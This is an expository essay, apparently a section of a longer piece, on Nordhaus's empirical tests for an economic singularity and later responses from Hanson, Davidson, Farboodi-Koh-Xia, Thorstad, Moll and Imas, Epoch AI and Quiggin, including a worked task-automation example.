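The economist Robin Hanson treated the paper as a clear set of predictions that failed. In *Failed Singularity Model*, he counts six predictions about the direction of economic trends and notes that four have the wrong sign in the data. He adds that the best estimates put the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital below one. Counting the elasticity as a seventh test gives five failures out of seven, as in the 2015 working paper. In the 2017 revision, Nordhaus calls the elasticity ambiguous, so Hanson's summary is a little harsher than Nordhaus's later one.

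Hanson rejected one model of a singularity but did not rule out others. He thought Nordhaus's model set "a good standard for future efforts" and asked whether anyone could find a simple, concrete model that fits the data better.

Nordhaus's conclusion is a hard challenge for anyone who expects cheaper computing alone to transform the economy soon, because computing costs had fallen rapidly for decades without doing so by the time his data ended. A Financial Times column for general readers, reprinted in Gulf News as *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy*, made much the same point. It put the singularity "many decades away" based on the two tests that favored one, and noted that the other tests pointed away from one.

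Nordhaus's tests do not measure how likely the trends are to break, so a reader can accept all of his results and still put the chance of a Singularity before 2100 at 5 percent or at 40 percent.

### Evidence about the next two decades

Davidson considers explosive growth less likely by 2040 because of Nordhaus's test results, which use data ending about a quarter of a century before that date. The results do not significantly change his probability for 2050 to 2100. He puts the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 30 percent, and his threshold for it, 30 percent growth in world output, is higher than Nordhaus's.

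He limits the result this way because he is unsure how much warning the tests would give. He expects economy-wide measures such as capital's share of income to give more warning than GDP, data on information technology to give more still, and data on machine learning to give the most. Nordhaus used the economy-wide measures and some data on information technology, but nothing as narrow as machine learning.

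Davidson cites a forecast that the market for deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, would grow by 42 percent a year from 2017 to 2023. If an industry made up 0.1 percent of the economy and grew at that rate while the whole economy grew by 3 percent a year, it would at first add only 0.04 percentage points to annual growth. It would take about 14 years to reach a tenth of output, and for most of that time it would barely show in national statistics. Davidson acknowledges that many small industries grow this fast for a while and never affect overall growth, but he thinks machine learning could be different because it might automate a large amount of mental work.

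Davidson also cites Erik Brynjolfsson's 2017 argument that a technology's economic effects can lag decades behind its cutting edge. If so, disappointing statistics do not rule out rapid growth later. But the same lag would delay the Singularity, so the argument weakens Nordhaus's evidence about 2080 much more than his evidence about 2030.

The growth theories Davidson favors give another reason to doubt that the postwar record is a good guide to the end of the century. In these theories, new ideas once raised output, more output supported more people, and more people had more ideas, so growth accelerated over the long run. This feedback loop broke around 1880, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children as incomes rose. AI that could do human work would restore it, because an economy can use its output to build more AI workers. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) also argue that an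 AI workforce that can expand in this way could plausibly speed up growth about tenfold, and find that nine counterarguments do not decisively rule this out.

If this account is right, almost all of Nordhaus's data come from the period when the loop was broken, so they contain little information about what would happen if AI closed it again. The account could still be wrong, and Davidson calls the evidence on such growth models hard to judge. Even if AI could replace workers in every task, he gives explosive growth only a "substantial" chance, at more than one third.

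### A threshold that past data cannot show

In a comment on the discussion site GreaterWrong, one reader of Nordhaus's paper objected that once AI crosses a certain threshold, it will improve itself faster and faster, and that this effect is "almost by definition invisible in present data". On this view, economic statistics would look strange only after the threshold, so earlier trends cannot show how close it is.

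Economic history gives this some support. By Hanson's estimates, reported in Gulf News, the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and every 15 years since the Second World War. The doubling time fell by a factor of nearly 280, then by a factor of 60. Another fall of similar size would bring it down to between three weeks and three months. It would have been very hard to predict the start of the industrial revolution from the farming era's growth figures. More detailed figures would have helped, though. Davidson points out that manufacturing was growing much faster than the rest of the economy before the industrial revolution noticeably affected GDP.

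Nordhaus expected the opposite, that signs of the change would appear well in advance. The length of the warning depends on how fast AI raises effective capital per worker. With an elasticity of 1.25 and growth of 10 percent a year, capital's share would take 94 years to rise from 40 to 80 percent, as calculated earlier. If effective capital per worker doubled every year instead, the rise would take 13 years, or about five with an elasticity of 2. So even by Nordhaus's reasoning, the warning could be too short to be of much use.

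Nordhaus is right about the warnings if machines take over work gradually and effective capital can grow only as fast as people can build factories, power plants and data centers. Capital's share would then climb for years or decades before growth reached 20 percent. The reader on GreaterWrong is right if AI has little economic effect below the threshold, improves itself faster than businesses can adopt it, and then raises production almost at once.

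That last condition is the hardest to meet, because even a machine far more intelligent than any person would need equipment, energy and materials to make the economy grow by 20 percent a year. If production took a decade to catch up, Nordhaus's indicators would not detect the leap in intelligence, but they could still provide warning of the economic Singularity, the event he was trying to date.

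The threshold argument also gives no date for a singularity. It removes a reason to think one is far away, but evidence that one is close would have to come from AI research, such as measurements of how much AI speeds up the development of its successors.

### Whether today's elasticity is the right test

*Data-Driven Automation*, by the MIT economists Maryam Farboodi, Andrew Koh and Anchi Xia, derives runaway growth without Nordhaus's requirement that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor stay above one.

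Task-based models divide production into many tasks. Within any one task, machines and people are perfect substitutes, so firms use whichever is cheaper. The tasks may be poor substitutes for each other. A hospital, for example, cannot make up for missing nurses with more billing software. In that case, as long as machines do a fixed set of tasks, capital and labor are also poor substitutes, and labor becomes a bottleneck. But firms can also give machines more tasks, which removes the bottleneck.

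A simplified version shows how much difference this makes. Suppose all tasks are alike, the elasticity of substitution between them is one half, and machines do a fraction γ of them. With effective capital AK and labor L, output Y satisfies

1/Y = γ²/(AK) + (1 − γ)²/L

Suppose AK and L both equal 1 and machines do half the tasks, and effective capital then increases ninefold. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from the paper.

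| | Start | Machines still do 50 percent of tasks | Machines expand to 90 percent of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 2 | 3.6 | 10 |
| Capital's share of income | 50 percent | 10 percent | 90 percent |
| Wage | 1 | 3.24 | 1 |

If the set of automated tasks stays fixed, capital's share of income collapses, as in Nordhaus's case with an elasticity of substitution below one. If firms can automate any task, they keep automating until a machine and a person cost the same for the last task automated. Output then equals AK + L, so capital and labor are perfect substitutes in the economy as a whole.

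An economist who estimated the elasticity while automation was barely spreading would get about one half and might conclude that no Singularity was possible. Though correct for that period, the estimate would be misleading about the future. Nordhaus allowed for a steady bias in technical change in some regressions, but this does not solve the problem, because spreading automation looks like technical change that favors capital. Its effects may therefore be counted as part of the bias, giving a low elasticity. Nordhaus's estimates fell when he allowed for the bias, though automation is only one possible reason.

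Farboodi, Koh and Xia argue that automation spreads because doing a task produces data that make machines better at it. When tasks are poor substitutes, the economy has to keep doing the ones machines are bad at, so it keeps producing the data that will eventually automate them. In their basic model, where capital is fixed and tasks don't share data, this leads to full automation in the long run if σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is no greater than 1/η. η is the percentage by which machines' productivity rises when data increase by 1 percent. When tasks substitute for each other too easily, capital goes to those that already have plenty of data, and people keep doing the rest. A low elasticity, which rules out a Singularity in Nordhaus's model, therefore makes full automation more likely in this one.

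Once firms can also accumulate capital, growth accelerates until output becomes infinite in a finite time. If machines do nearly everything, output is approximately AK, where K is capital and A is its productivity. With a savings rate s and depreciation rate δ, the growth rate is at least sA − δ. A improves at a fixed rate in Nordhaus's model, but in this model it rises with output because more production generates more data. Each increase in output therefore raises the growth rate.

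In the new model, an elasticity below one today no longer counts as evidence against an approaching singularity. Weak wage growth does not either, because wages stagnate in the long run in this model, whereas they soar in Nordhaus's. Capital's share should still rise and output growth should still accelerate, so Nordhaus's tests of those two trends remain useful.

The model does not show that a Singularity is near, and it gives no calendar date. It assumes that machines can learn any task given enough data and that data never lose their value. Even so, automation can be very slow. In simulations where capital is fixed and tasks are poor substitutes, automation advances roughly with the logarithm of time, so it progresses about as much between years 10 and 100 as between years 1 and 10. Automation can also concentrate in a few industries. If software tasks share data mainly with one another,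 they automate first and attract capital that might have gone elsewhere, which can delay automation in the rest of the economy. National averages could then show little change while a few industries changed completely.

### Economic growth and machine intelligence

Some later discussion confuses Nordhaus's economic Singularity with a claim about machine intelligence, but the philosopher David Thorstad separates the two in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He argues against the idea that AI systems will improve themselves until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In a footnote citing Nordhaus's 2021 article, he distinguishes this idea from "weaker economic claims", which he considers highly contentious but worth taking seriously.

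Neither claim determines whether the other is true, because machines no smarter than people could make growth very fast if they were cheap enough to build by the billion. But Thorstad cites research relevant to both, which found that chips kept improving on schedule between 1971 and 2014 only because research spending rose enough to offset an eighteen-fold fall in research productivity. Nordhaus's model assumes a constant rate of improvement. If that rate fell as ideas became harder to find, his Singularity would come later, unless AI took over enough of the research to compensate.

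The comments on Riley Harris's summary of Thorstad's paper show how easily readers conflate claims about the technological singularity with claims about the economic one. One commenter insisted that Thorstad was writing about the technological singularity, not the economic one. Another saw no distinction and said that Nordhaus used "economic singularity" in the same sense, although Nordhaus's definition concerns only growth. A third suggested defining the singularity as a more than tenfold expansion of the economy within a decade, which requires growth of about 26 percent a year, between Nordhaus's threshold and Davidson's.

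### Current growth forecasts

Forecasts of economic growth with AI now vary widely. Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, contrasts the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add about 0.1 percentage points to annual growth over the next few years, with the research group Epoch AI, which has suggested that growth could exceed 20 percent a year once certain preconditions are met.

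The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect AI capabilities to keep growing explosively but think economic growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline and make no claim about 2080 or 2100. They recommend thinking about how rich a country will become before choosing a growth rate. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7 percent a year, and one that grows tenfold in that time grows by 16.6 percent a year. At Nordhaus's threshold of 20 percent, an economy would grow about fifteenfold over the same period.

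Moll and Imas agree that a textbook model can produce explosive growth, but they list five assumptions that must all hold for it to happen:

- Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that machines produce, instead of shifting toward personal services or goods that need scarce materials.
- Someone can buy the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
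- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research, so technology itself advances explosively.

They have also bet that growth in US output per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033. Winning would not show that their baseline was right, since they would also win if growth reached 12 percent.

Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* treats automation very differently. In its simulations, growth may exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated 30 percent of economically useful tasks, though growth above 30 percent a year requires automating roughly 50 to 70 percent of tasks. Such growth might not last. In the simplified task model above, with machines limited to 30 percent of tasks, even unlimited capital could only double what people produce without machines. An economy growing 20 percent a year would reach that limit in about four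 years. It could therefore cross Nordhaus's threshold briefly, without the permanent acceleration his model predicts.

The economist John Quiggin (2026), in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, focuses on the elasticity of demand for computation, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 percent. He says this elasticity has been so close to one for decades that information technology's share of the economy has stayed broadly constant. If superintelligent AI agents become a reality, he expects AI to grow fast enough to take over the economy. Otherwise, AI may transform fields such as coding and mathematics and leave others largely unchanged, in which case most of the money invested in data centers will be lost. He finds this second outcome a bit more plausible at present, but thinks no one can tell for sure.

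If the price of computation halves every year for ten years, total spending on it doubles with a demand elasticity of 1.1 and falls by half with an elasticity of 0.9. When computation is a small part of firms' costs, their elasticity of demand for it nearly equals their elasticity of substitution between computation and other inputs, the quantity on which Nordhaus's result depends.
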